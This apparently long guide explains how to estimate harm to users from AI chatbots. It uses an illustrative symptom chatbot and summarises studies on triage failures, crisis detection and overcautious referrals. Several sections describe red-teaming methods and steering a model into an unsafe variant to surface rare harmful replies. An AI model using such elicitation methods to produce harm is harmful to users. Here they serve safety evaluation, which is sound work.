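N is the number of conversations in a month and e is the share in which the person has an emergency, so N × e is the number of people exposed to the hazard. The failure rate f is the share of those people whom the chatbot tells to wait. Of the people who get that advice, a share a act on it, and h is the share of the resulting delays that end in lasting injury or death. Suppose that half of the wrongly reassured people act on the advice and that one delay in ten does lasting damage:

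| Illustrative month | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| People with an emergency (2%) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Chatbot tells them to wait (10% and 2%) | 400 | 80 |
| They act on the advice and delay care (50%) | 200 | 40 |
| The delay causes lasting injury or death (10%) | 20 | 4 |

Each step needs its own evidence. Logs or a pilot give the share of emergencies, a stress test gives the failure rate, tests with people give the share who act on the answer, and medical research gives the share harmed by late treatment. Each share must also apply to the people who remain after the previous step. For example, volunteers in a test may follow reassuring advice about a mild headache half the time, but people with crushing chest pain may follow it far less often.

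The chatbot did not necessarily cause all 200 delays. If 12% of these people would have waited anyway after a web search or a call to the nurse's line, version A's wrong advice caused only 176 of them. By the same reasoning, up to 432 of the 3,600 people whom version A advised correctly would have waited without it. The chain therefore gives the gross harm from bad answers, which can be large even when the application prevents more delays than it causes.

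### Which assumption matters most

Doubling any one of the shares doubles the result, so they all matter equally in the formula, but some are more uncertain than others. The following table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Plausible range (illustrative) | Serious harms a month, version A | Serious harms a month, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
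| Share of emergencies | 1% to 4% | 10 to 40 | 2 to 8 |
| Failure rate, from 1,000 test emergencies | A: 8.3% to 12.0%; B: 1.3% to 3.1% | 17 to 24 | 3 to 6 |
| Share who act on the advice | 20% to 80% | 8 to 32 | 2 to 6 |
| Share of delays that do lasting damage | 1% to 30% | 2 to 60 | 0.4 to 12 |

The last assumption adds the most uncertainty, and testing the chatbot does not reduce it. A few hours' delay can be disastrous in a stroke but make little difference to a broken wrist, so the assessor should split the emergencies by type and ask doctors for a separate figure for each. Running another 1,000 emergencies through the chatbot would narrow the range in the second row, which is already the narrowest for version A.

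If all four assumptions were at the bottom of their ranges, version A would seriously harm about one person every three months. If all four were at the top, it would harm about 230 people a month. Neither extreme is likely, but giving only the central figure of 20 a month would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

The comparison between the versions is much more reliable, because both serve the same people. The share of emergencies cancels out, and so do the last two shares if they are the same for both versions. That leaves the failure rates, and A's is five times B's. People may find B's reassurance more convincing because B gives it so rarely, but even if everyone B wrongly reassured stayed at home, that would be 80 people, against 200 for A. B could still do more harm if its few failures were strokes and A's were mostly broken wrists, so the assessor should check which emergencies each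 version misses.

### Severity scales and misleading averages

Most harms are neither trivial nor fatal, so assessors sort them into levels. Suppose the doctors and patients who set the limits for the symptom chatbot agree on four. They also assume that half of the people whom the chatbot needlessly sends to urgent care actually go, and that 30% of delays lead to a hospital stay with full recovery:

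| Illustrative people affected each month | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4: lasting injury or death | 20 | 4 |
| Level 3: hospital stay, full recovery | 60 | 12 |
| Level 2: a needless urgent visit, or some extra hours of pain | 1,320 | 4,984 |
| Level 1: a vague answer | 5,200 | 4,000 |
| Average level | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Version B has the worse average severity, although it causes a fifth as many deaths and lasting injuries. The level numbers only rank the harms, but averaging them treats a death as twice as bad as a needless visit. A risk matrix, which multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score, can go wrong in the same way. A very common nuisance (5 × 1) and a very rare death (1 × 5) both score 5.

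An assessor who needs a single total has to replace the level numbers with weights that express how bad each harm is. With weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for the four levels, version A still has the better total. Version B does better if a death or lasting injury is given more than about 190 times the weight of a needless visit, and many people would set the ratio far higher. The counts for each level should always appear next to the total so that readers can apply their own weights.

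An average that looks safe can hide missed emergencies. In the psychiatric triage study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the 15 chatbots missed 23 emergencies, even though their recommendations were on average 0.47 levels more urgent than the correct answer on a four-level scale. Recognising all 23 would have raised that average only to about 0.48.

An average over different kinds of harm can hide a decline in one of them. When OpenAI tested its new voice model GPT-Live-1 in July 2026, the model's average score over six categories was 0.93, up from 0.89 for the older voice mode. The score for self-harm conversations rose from 0.89 to 0.96, but the score for emotional reliance (users becoming unhealthily attached to the chatbot) fell from 0.88 to 0.82.

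A severity scale can also prevent a false alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than its predecessor in several categories, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was mild. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

Graders have trouble at the boundaries between levels, however. OpenAI's automated monitor recognised 97.6% of clear level-3 cases but put borderline ones at level 3 or above only 69% of the time. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to simulate an unforeseen harm. The monitor still rated 95% of the level-3 cases at least 2, but rated fewer than half as 3. A grader may therefore rate an unfamiliar harm too low, so people should read some of the cases it considers moderate.

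### The same answer for different users

The severity of harm depends on the user as well as the answer. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot suggests losing one to two pounds a week, cutting calories moderately and doing cardio three or four times a week. This is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner with a supportive family, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old with few friends who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

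To measure how much such differences matter, the researchers collected about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance. They used LLMs to pick out the posts that asked for advice and turn them into general questions, and two researchers chose six questions for each of eight themes, such as managing debt. Professionals who reported experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The researchers kept three client profiles per vulnerability level for each theme.

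GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the user. A fourth model, o3, then rated each answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The first time, it rated the answer for a generic user, considering how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. The second time, it followed the same steps but also saw one of the client profiles. Kempermann and colleagues report these average scores:

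| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: grader knows nothing about the user | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Health: low vulnerability | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Health: medium vulnerability | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Health: high vulnerability | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Finance: grader knows nothing about the user | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Finance: low vulnerability | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Finance: medium vulnerability | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
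| Finance: high vulnerability | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The answers had not changed, but their rating for highly vulnerable users dropped from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". The differences between the three models are tiny compared with the differences between users, so an assessor would gain much less from choosing the best-scoring model than from finding out who the users are.

Real people may mention their circumstances, which would let the model adapt, so in a second study the researchers added one, three or five facts from the user's profile to each question. They chose the facts either by how relevant professionals thought they were to safe advice or by how likely regular LLM users (100 per theme) said they would be to mention them. With more facts, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about one point below the score from a grader who knew nothing about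 the user. The way of choosing the facts made no significant difference, which isn't surprising because the two lists of five facts for health questions had 4.5 in common on average.

Kempermann and colleagues call the work exploratory. They did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, which they consider the study's fundamental limitation. Three profiles per level are not a representative sample of vulnerable people, and users may disclose different things in practice than they say they would. Each test was a single question and answer, without follow-up questions or the memory of earlier chats that ChatGPT and Claude now have. The method may also exaggerate the gap, because a grader given a list of someone's troubles may rate an answer as more dangerous than the facts justify. Only expert ratings could show how far this happened. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy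 than its size because it was the same for three models and two subjects.

In the chain from exposure to harm, vulnerability can raise several of the shares at once. Suppose that 15% of the symptom chatbot's 4,000 users with emergencies write in a second language, and that version A tells 20% of them to wait, compared with about 8% of the others. Suppose also that 70% of them act on the advice, perhaps because they have nobody nearby to ask, compared with about 41% of the others:

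| Illustrative month, version A | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|
| People with an emergency | 600 | 3,400 |
| Chatbot tells them to wait | 120 | 280 |
| They delay care | 84 | 116 |

The totals are still 400 and 200, but one-seventh of users now account for 42% of the delays. People in this group are about four times as likely as other users to delay care because of the chatbot.

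### How many users are in crisis

Mental health shows how much the first step of the chain matters. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) defines a mental health crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's ability to cope, often with suicidal thoughts or self-injury. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of ChatGPT users who show signs of such a crisis in a given week. The third column below multiplies those shares by the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

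| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 900 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added up. The February 2026 update gives no new shares, and Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides* still quoted the 2025 estimate in November 2026. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's models several times since that estimate.

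False alarms can inflate any estimate of something rare, including this one, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. Suppose the detector finds 90% of the people with suicidal plans and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. If the true share were 0.056%, or about 500,000 people, the estimate would be 0.15%, or 1.35 million. The estimate can also be too low, because a detector that looks for explicit signs misses people who only hint.

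A yearly total can't be calculated from a weekly figure alone either. It could be anywhere from 1.35 million, if the same people were in crisis every week, to about 70 million, if they were different people each week.

Outsiders know least about the next step in the chain, how often ChatGPT fails these people. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated tests rated the updated GPT-5 as following the desired behaviour 91% of the time, up from 77%. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.35 million would not show how many people ChatGPT fails, because those conversations are a stress test. In a document on GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes such tests as closer to a "worst case".

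OpenAI reports that bad replies in these conversations fell by an estimated 65% in live traffic, but it doesn't give the starting rate. If ChatGPT had initially failed 1% of the 1.35 million people, the number it failed each week would have fallen from 13,500 to 4,725. If it had failed 0.1%, the number would have fallen from 1,350 to 473. Clinicians don't fully agree on what counts as a failure, and their agreement ranged from 71% to 77% when they rated replies for OpenAI.

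Public benchmarks can't fill the gap. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that 73 queries (0.39%) in the health benchmarks it examined mentioned suicidal thoughts. That is a larger share than in ChatGPT messages, but only nine of the 73 were in conversational benchmarks, which is too few to estimate a failure rate.

A developer's own traffic is a better source. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compares test-set estimates for Ash, a mental health chatbot, with 20,000 real conversations. It examines how the risk of suicide and self-harm appeared in use and how reliably two safeguards, the model and a separate filter, gave people crisis resources.

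### Safeguards outside the conversation

Some products have a further safeguard that can prevent harm after a bad reply, such as an alert to a parent. This adds another factor to the formula, the share of cases in which the safeguard fails. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental alerts for dangerous chats, and published its first dedicated tests for users under 18.

The US non-profit Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. According to Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?*, ChatGPT also failed to suggest professional help in more than a quarter of the tests where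 it should have.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If OpenAI is right, the alerts may work for most families, whose accounts have been linked for months. Common Sense Media's findings would mean that no alert comes when a teenager first mentions suicide. An assessor could settle this by testing both new and older accounts and recording how long each alert takes to arrive. Neither side's figures show how many teenagers are affected.

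### Psychiatric emergencies in 15 chatbots

Weilnhammer and colleagues directly measured how often chatbots fail in psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the same few cases and chatbots recur throughout the data.

In all 23 failures, the chatbots recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate one. They had often detected that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer look after themselves, but assigned the lower urgency level because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. All 23 answers were given with high stated confidence, so a developer could not have caught these errors by sending uncertain cases to a human.

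Newer models did not consistently recognise more emergencies. Across four model families with an older and a newer version, the share recognised rose by 7.1 and 4.2 percentage points in two, fell by 3.6 points in one and stayed the same in the other.

The 5.5% should not be multiplied by the 1.35 million ChatGPT users either. Many people who mention suicidal plans do not need immediate assessment, and many psychiatric emergencies involve no suicidal thoughts. The study also tested models through their programming interfaces, without the filters and instructions of the consumer products, and did not examine what users would do with the advice. It shows that the emergencies current models miss tend to be those without the best-known warning signs, and an assessor can add such cases to the tests for the symptom chatbot's sixth hazard.

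### Harm from too much caution

Of the 786 wrong answers in the psychiatric study, 763 recommended more urgent care than necessary. The chatbots did this in 53.8% of the routine cases and 80.4% of those that needed an assessment within a week. Someone who could have waited for an appointment might spend a night in an emergency department, pay for the visit and be less willing to ask for help again.

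Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency more (rank correlation −0.73), but part of this trade-off is avoidable. The chatbots mostly agreed on which cases were more urgent than others and differed in the thresholds they set between urgency levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated a correction to each chatbot's thresholds and applied it to newly worded messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots recognised as many emergencies as before. Nobody has shown that the corrections also work on new cases.

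The symptom chatbot's needless referrals follow a separate chain from wrong answer to harm. In this illustrative example, version A wrongly recommends urgent care to 2,400 people a month and version B to 9,920. If half of them go, B causes 3,760 more needless visits than A but prevents 160 delays, 16 of which would have caused lasting injury or death. That is about 24 needless visits for each delay prevented, and 235 for each lasting injury or death prevented. The extra visits also lengthen the queue for other patients, although end-user risk excludes harm to third parties.

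False alarms can even reduce the benefit that they are supposed to buy. Suppose that 75% of the people whom the chatbot correctly sends to emergency care go, and that half of those it wrongly tells to wait go anyway:

| Illustrative month | Version A | Version B | Version B, after false alarms lower trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot correctly advises emergency care | 3,600 | 3,920 | 3,920 |
| Share who follow that advice | 75% | 75% | 70% |
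| They go to emergency care | 2,700 | 2,940 | 2,744 |
| Chatbot tells them to wait, but they go anyway | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Total who get emergency care | 2,900 | 2,980 | 2,784 |

Version B gets only 80 more people to hospital than version A, because many of the people A wrongly reassures go anyway. If version B's false alarms lowered the share of people who follow correct advice from 75% to below 73%, it would get fewer people to hospital than A. Weilnhammer and colleagues mention this possible loss of trust but did not measure it. A developer can measure it in a test with people by giving some participants several false alarms before the real emergency.

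Assessors should also check whether refusals harm users. If a chatbot answers every mention of sadness with only a hotline number, someone who wanted to talk about a divorce may stop describing how they feel, which leaves the chatbot less chance of detecting if they get worse. A grader may still rate those answers as safe. Assessors can find needless refusals by counting how many of the test set's harmless prompts that resemble risky ones receive no useful answer.

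### Harm that builds up over many conversations

So far every harm has come from a single reply. Repeated use raises the chance of meeting at least one failure, and this part is easy to calculate. If a failure occurs with probability r in each conversation and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one in n conversations is:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Someone who uses the symptom chatbot once a month for a year has a 13% chance of receiving at least one needless urgent referral with version A and a 46% chance with version B.

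The formula doesn't apply to other harms, which develop because each conversation affects the next. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which took the role of a therapist named Harry, and the record runs to nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents, her closest friend and her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. We can't tell from the record whether she would have confided in one of them without the chatbot. But a grader who read the replies one at a time could find each of them kind and reasonable and miss that she was telling nobody else.

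Developers have begun to test longer conversations. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in many-turn conversations with simulated users in distress, where each of the model's replies affected what the user said next. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. Even if 99% of messages comply, a conversation with 200 replies has an 87% chance of containing at least one that doesn't, assuming failures are independent. The score also doesn't measure harm from conversations in which every message complies, and a simulated conversation doesn't cover months of someone's life.

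Usage records cover longer periods but don't establish causes. People who feel worse may talk to a chatbot more, so a link between heavy use and distress does not show which came first. OpenAI reported that teenagers stopped or paused within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. Without a similar group who saw no reminder, this is weak evidence of the reminder's effect, because many of those chats would have ended anyway.

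Random assignment solves that problem for common outcomes. A developer could show reminders to half of its users, or vary how strongly the chatbot encourages people to talk to friends, and ask them some weeks later about their sleep, their mood and who they have confided in. For the most serious outcomes, the trial would have to be impractically large. If one user in 1,000 needed hospital treatment for self-harm in a year, a trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to detect a halving of that rate. It would also need to protect participants while it ran.

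## Failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample

The symptom chatbot may still give dangerous advice even if an assessor finds none in 1,000 ordinary conversations. If it does so in one conversation in 1,000 on average, it has a 37% chance of passing that test, and after release it would give dangerous advice to about 200 people a month.

### The rule of three

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 conversations with no failures, the bound is 0.3%, so the result is compatible with up to 600 failures a month in 200,000 conversations. For 300 emergencies with no failures, the bound is 1%, or up to 40 of the 4,000 emergencies in a month.

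The derivation is short. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this bound in 1983, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

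The symptom chatbot's pass rule for hazards 4 and 6 was no failures in 300 test cases, which supports a limit of 1% and nothing stricter. That is a weak guarantee for a person at risk of suicide. Stricter limits need far more cases:

| Limit on the failure rate | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
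| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The chatbot handles 4,000 emergencies a month, so it would take more than six years to reach 300,000. Even a system within the limit could fail such a test. It would have a 78% chance of at least one failure if its true rate were half the limit, and a 26% chance if its rate were a tenth of the limit.

An LLM could write 300,000 test emergencies in a few days, but they would not be independent. If 300 clean replies come from 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.7, they provide about as much evidence as 41 independent replies. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 7%, or about 280 people a month. A grader with a specificity of 0.995 would also wrongly flag about 1,500 of 300,000 acceptable replies, and someone would have to read all the flagged replies to establish that the run was clean.

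Kaur, who works at a security company, measures how strongly a test with no failures favours the lower of two possible failure rates. With 520 cases, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, a test with no failures is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000. Exactly one failure would be more informative about those two rates, since it is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher one. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites with this method and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

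An assessor can instead count something more common than the failure itself. Kaur points out that a stricter scoring rule, which also flags borderline replies, raises the measured rate and can make a rare category detectable in a feasible test. For the symptom chatbot, the assessor could count replies that mention emergency care only after several paragraphs of home remedies. This would estimate the rate of near misses, and the assessor would need other evidence about how often a near miss becomes a real failure.

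### What stress tests and red teaming add

A stress test concentrates on hard or dangerous cases, and in red teaming people deliberately try to make the system fail. Either method can prove that the system is capable of a failure too rare to appear in a random sample, because one reproducible example is enough. Runs without a failure don't prove that the system is incapable of it, however many there are.

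Red-team exercises also show how easily a failure occurs. For example, a red teamer playing a man with a stroke might get the chatbot to recommend rest by insisting twice that it is only a migraine, as real patients do. A failure that appears only after fifty carefully constructed messages matters much less for end-user risk, although it may matter a great deal for misuse. Red teamers assessing risk to users should therefore spend most of their time imitating frightened, stubborn or confused people.

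The success rate of red-teaming attempts does not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 public exercise in which the non-profit Humane Intelligence enrolled 457 US residents for NIST's pilot evaluation. The participants tried to produce as many violations as possible from three LLMs, for instance by getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice. If 30% of their attempts had worked (an invented figure), it would not follow that 30% of people planning dinner receive harmful advice. For a later exercise, the organisers picked red teamers from the 30 highest scorers, which is a sensible way to find faults but moves the success rate even further from the rate in ordinary use.

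Red teaming also has weaknesses as evidence that a system is safe. Kennedy and colleagues list the common criticisms that in-house teams may know too much about the system, rely on the developer's categories of harm, or have members who are too alike. They propose public exercises as a remedy, though some of these researchers work for the organisation that runs such exercises. A broader team should find more kinds of failure, but its success rate would still depend on how hard it tried.

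The number of attempts a tester makes can greatly change the reported attack success rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the rate is 1% when every attempt is counted separately. For the same system, it is about 10% if a tester gets ten attempts per task and needs only one success, and 63% with 100 attempts. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the number of attempts, the model's settings and the prompt templates all affect the rate, and that researchers have no agreed way of judging success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude that many claims about which system is safer are based on comparing measurements of different things.

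Scores from developers' own stress tests may not be comparable over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* reports scores on a set of challenging prompts but warns against comparing them directly with scores in earlier documents, because the policies, graders and datasets have changed.

A failed attack is informative only if the same attack would have worked on an unsafe system. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that is strong evidence that the system is acceptable, because the campaign is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. An ordinary test at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean cases to provide equally strong evidence. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, it would be only 1.5 times as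 likely to fail against an acceptable system. An assessor can estimate the campaign's success rate against unsafe systems by planting a known fault in a copy of the application and seeing how many red teamers find it.

### Sampling more from the dangerous cases

Once red teaming has identified a dangerous kind of case, the assessor can often estimate how many failures it causes. Suppose, for illustration, that logs show 20 of the 4,000 people with emergencies each month insist on a harmless explanation. The assessor writes 200 new cases of this kind, and version B tells the person to wait in 30% of them. The estimate is 20 × 0.3, or six failures a month. A random sample of 300 emergencies would have a 64% chance of containing none of these failures.

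The same approach gives a tighter bound when a test finds no failures. If 3,000 emergencies produce no failures, the failure rate among emergencies is below 1 in 1,000, or at most four people a month. Emergencies are 2% of the traffic, so a random sample would need 150,000 conversations to include 3,000 of them.

The weak point is identifying the dangerous group. If the method for finding emergencies in the logs misses 5% of them, perhaps because the person complained only of tiredness, the assessment leaves out 200 people a month. These subtle cases are also the ones the chatbot is most likely to get wrong. The assessor should have doctors read a random sample of the conversations classed as ordinary, but even if they find no emergencies in 500 conversations, the method could still be missing more than 1,000 a month.

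### Weighted sampling with a correction

The second source of rare failures is chance in the model's own replies. The chatbot may handle a message correctly 9,999 times and badly once. Finding that reply by repetition takes tens of thousands of runs for each message, but Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do it with a few hundred. They use importance sampling, an established statistical method:

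1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Angell and colleagues derive the pattern from the difference between its activity on safe and unsafe examples.
2. Tune the unsafe version so that it produces harmful replies often but otherwise stays close to the original. For example, it may write only the first few words before the original model takes over.
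3. Collect replies from the unsafe version, and have a grader mark the harmful ones.
4. Weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version.

With k replies, the estimate is:

estimated rate = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ) ÷ k

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, and w is the reply's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version writes 500 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and each harmful reply is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the original model is then 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an assessor who drew 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

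Angell and colleagues tested this on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply when the model answered each 10,000 times. The weighted estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for invented facts and excessive agreement with the user, which can affect people asking innocent questions, though it was tested on only 20 leading questions for each.

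The estimates were very sensitive to wording. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing the meaning. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. The rate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the rate for everyone who asks the same thing.

The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer who rents a model from another company doesn't have. It depends on an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original, and it covers only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. It also magnifies grader errors. In the example above, suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply that both versions are equally likely to write. That reply has a weight of 1, so it adds 1/500 to the estimate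 and makes the estimate 21 times too high. To catch such errors, people should read the flagged replies with the largest weights.

Other methods need only the model's replies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for progressively more severe behaviour while keeping track of its probability. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, four levels give a probability of 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, use extreme amounts of computing resources. The probability applies to prompts from a mathematical distribution that the researchers constructed, and nobody knows how it relates to the messages people send. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing models, but can't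 be multiplied by 200,000 conversations to predict the number of failures.

### Extrapolating from the worst results

The third method uses the most dangerous cases in a small test to predict what a much larger number of cases would bring. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, introduced it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They begin by estimating each test prompt's failure probability, which can be small but above zero even if the model has never failed on it. They then rank the prompts, take the ten with the highest probabilities and convert each probability p into a score:

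score = −ln(−ln p)

According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, the highest scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten points and extend it.

Suppose an assessor tests 1,000 emergencies. The tenth worst has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and the worst 1 in 1,000 (illustrative figures). To keep things simple, the line goes through just these two points:

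| Number of emergencies | Failure probability of the worst one | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 180 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 50 | 3.9 |

Because the line is straight, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion, here a quarter, with each tenfold increase in the number of emergencies. Among 100,000 emergencies, the developer should expect at least one that the chatbot would get wrong in about 2% of attempts.

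Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a system look safer than it is. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the simpler method's in 72%.

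For speed, most of these tests measured the probability of a single harmful sentence. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's failure probability would exceed 50%.

The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the later ones. A 2026 follow-up, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, finds that the forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error. They are too low when the test set misses a rare kind of case with a high failure rate. If the chatbot always mishandles a kind of emergency that makes up one in 5,000, a test of 1,000 emergencies has an 82% chance of not including it, and extrapolating from the other results will not reveal it. The paper proposes training models so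 that their failures are easier to forecast. The evidence for this so far comes from a password game and a simple simulated world.

Angell and colleagues combined the two methods. They used weighted estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. Since they split the rewordings at random, the two groups mostly contained different versions of the same requests, so the test shows that the method can handle new wording, but not whether it can handle new subjects.

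### Worst-of-k scoring

Health benchmarks use a simpler statistic, the worst of k replies. The assessor gets several replies to each message, takes the lowest score among k of them, and averages these minimums across messages. OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria from 262 physicians, reports both this statistic and the average score. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the leading models at the time had worst-case scores about a third lower than their averages.

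In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to six models from mid-2025, with ten replies to each of 60 clinical questions. By k = 10, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 had fallen by about two-thirds. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for up to three replies and about 0.4 for ten. MedGPT, a specialised model, did best but still lost a third of its score. Medlinker, which owns MedGPT, employs several of the researchers. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, including its own.

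When an answer can only pass or fail, worst-of-k is the chance of passing all k attempts. In *HealthCraft* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24.8% of simulated emergency-medicine tasks on one attempt and 13.8% on all three, while GPT-5.4 passed 12.6% and 3.1%.

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports scores for still newer models on the 610 mental-health conversations in HealthBench. GPT-5.5 scored 0.624 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620, but on 119 especially hard conversations they scored 0.404 and 0.415. These are averages over different conversations, so they show how much harder some cases are, but not how much the answers to one person's question would vary.

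Worst-of-k reveals occasional failures only if they are fairly common. If each of a chatbot's replies has a 90% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, its average is 0.9, its worst-of-3 score is about 0.73 and its worst-of-10 score is about 0.35. A chatbot that fails once in 100,000 replies has a worst-of-10 score of 0.9999, which looks perfect. Because worst-of-k always keeps the lowest score, it is also sensitive to the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly fails 0.5% of good replies lowers a flawless chatbot's worst-of-10 score to about 0.95.

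### Claims that no test before release can support

A test can support a claim such as "version B tells fewer than 1% of people with the tested kinds of emergency to wait, at 95% confidence", but claims about rare harm often go further.

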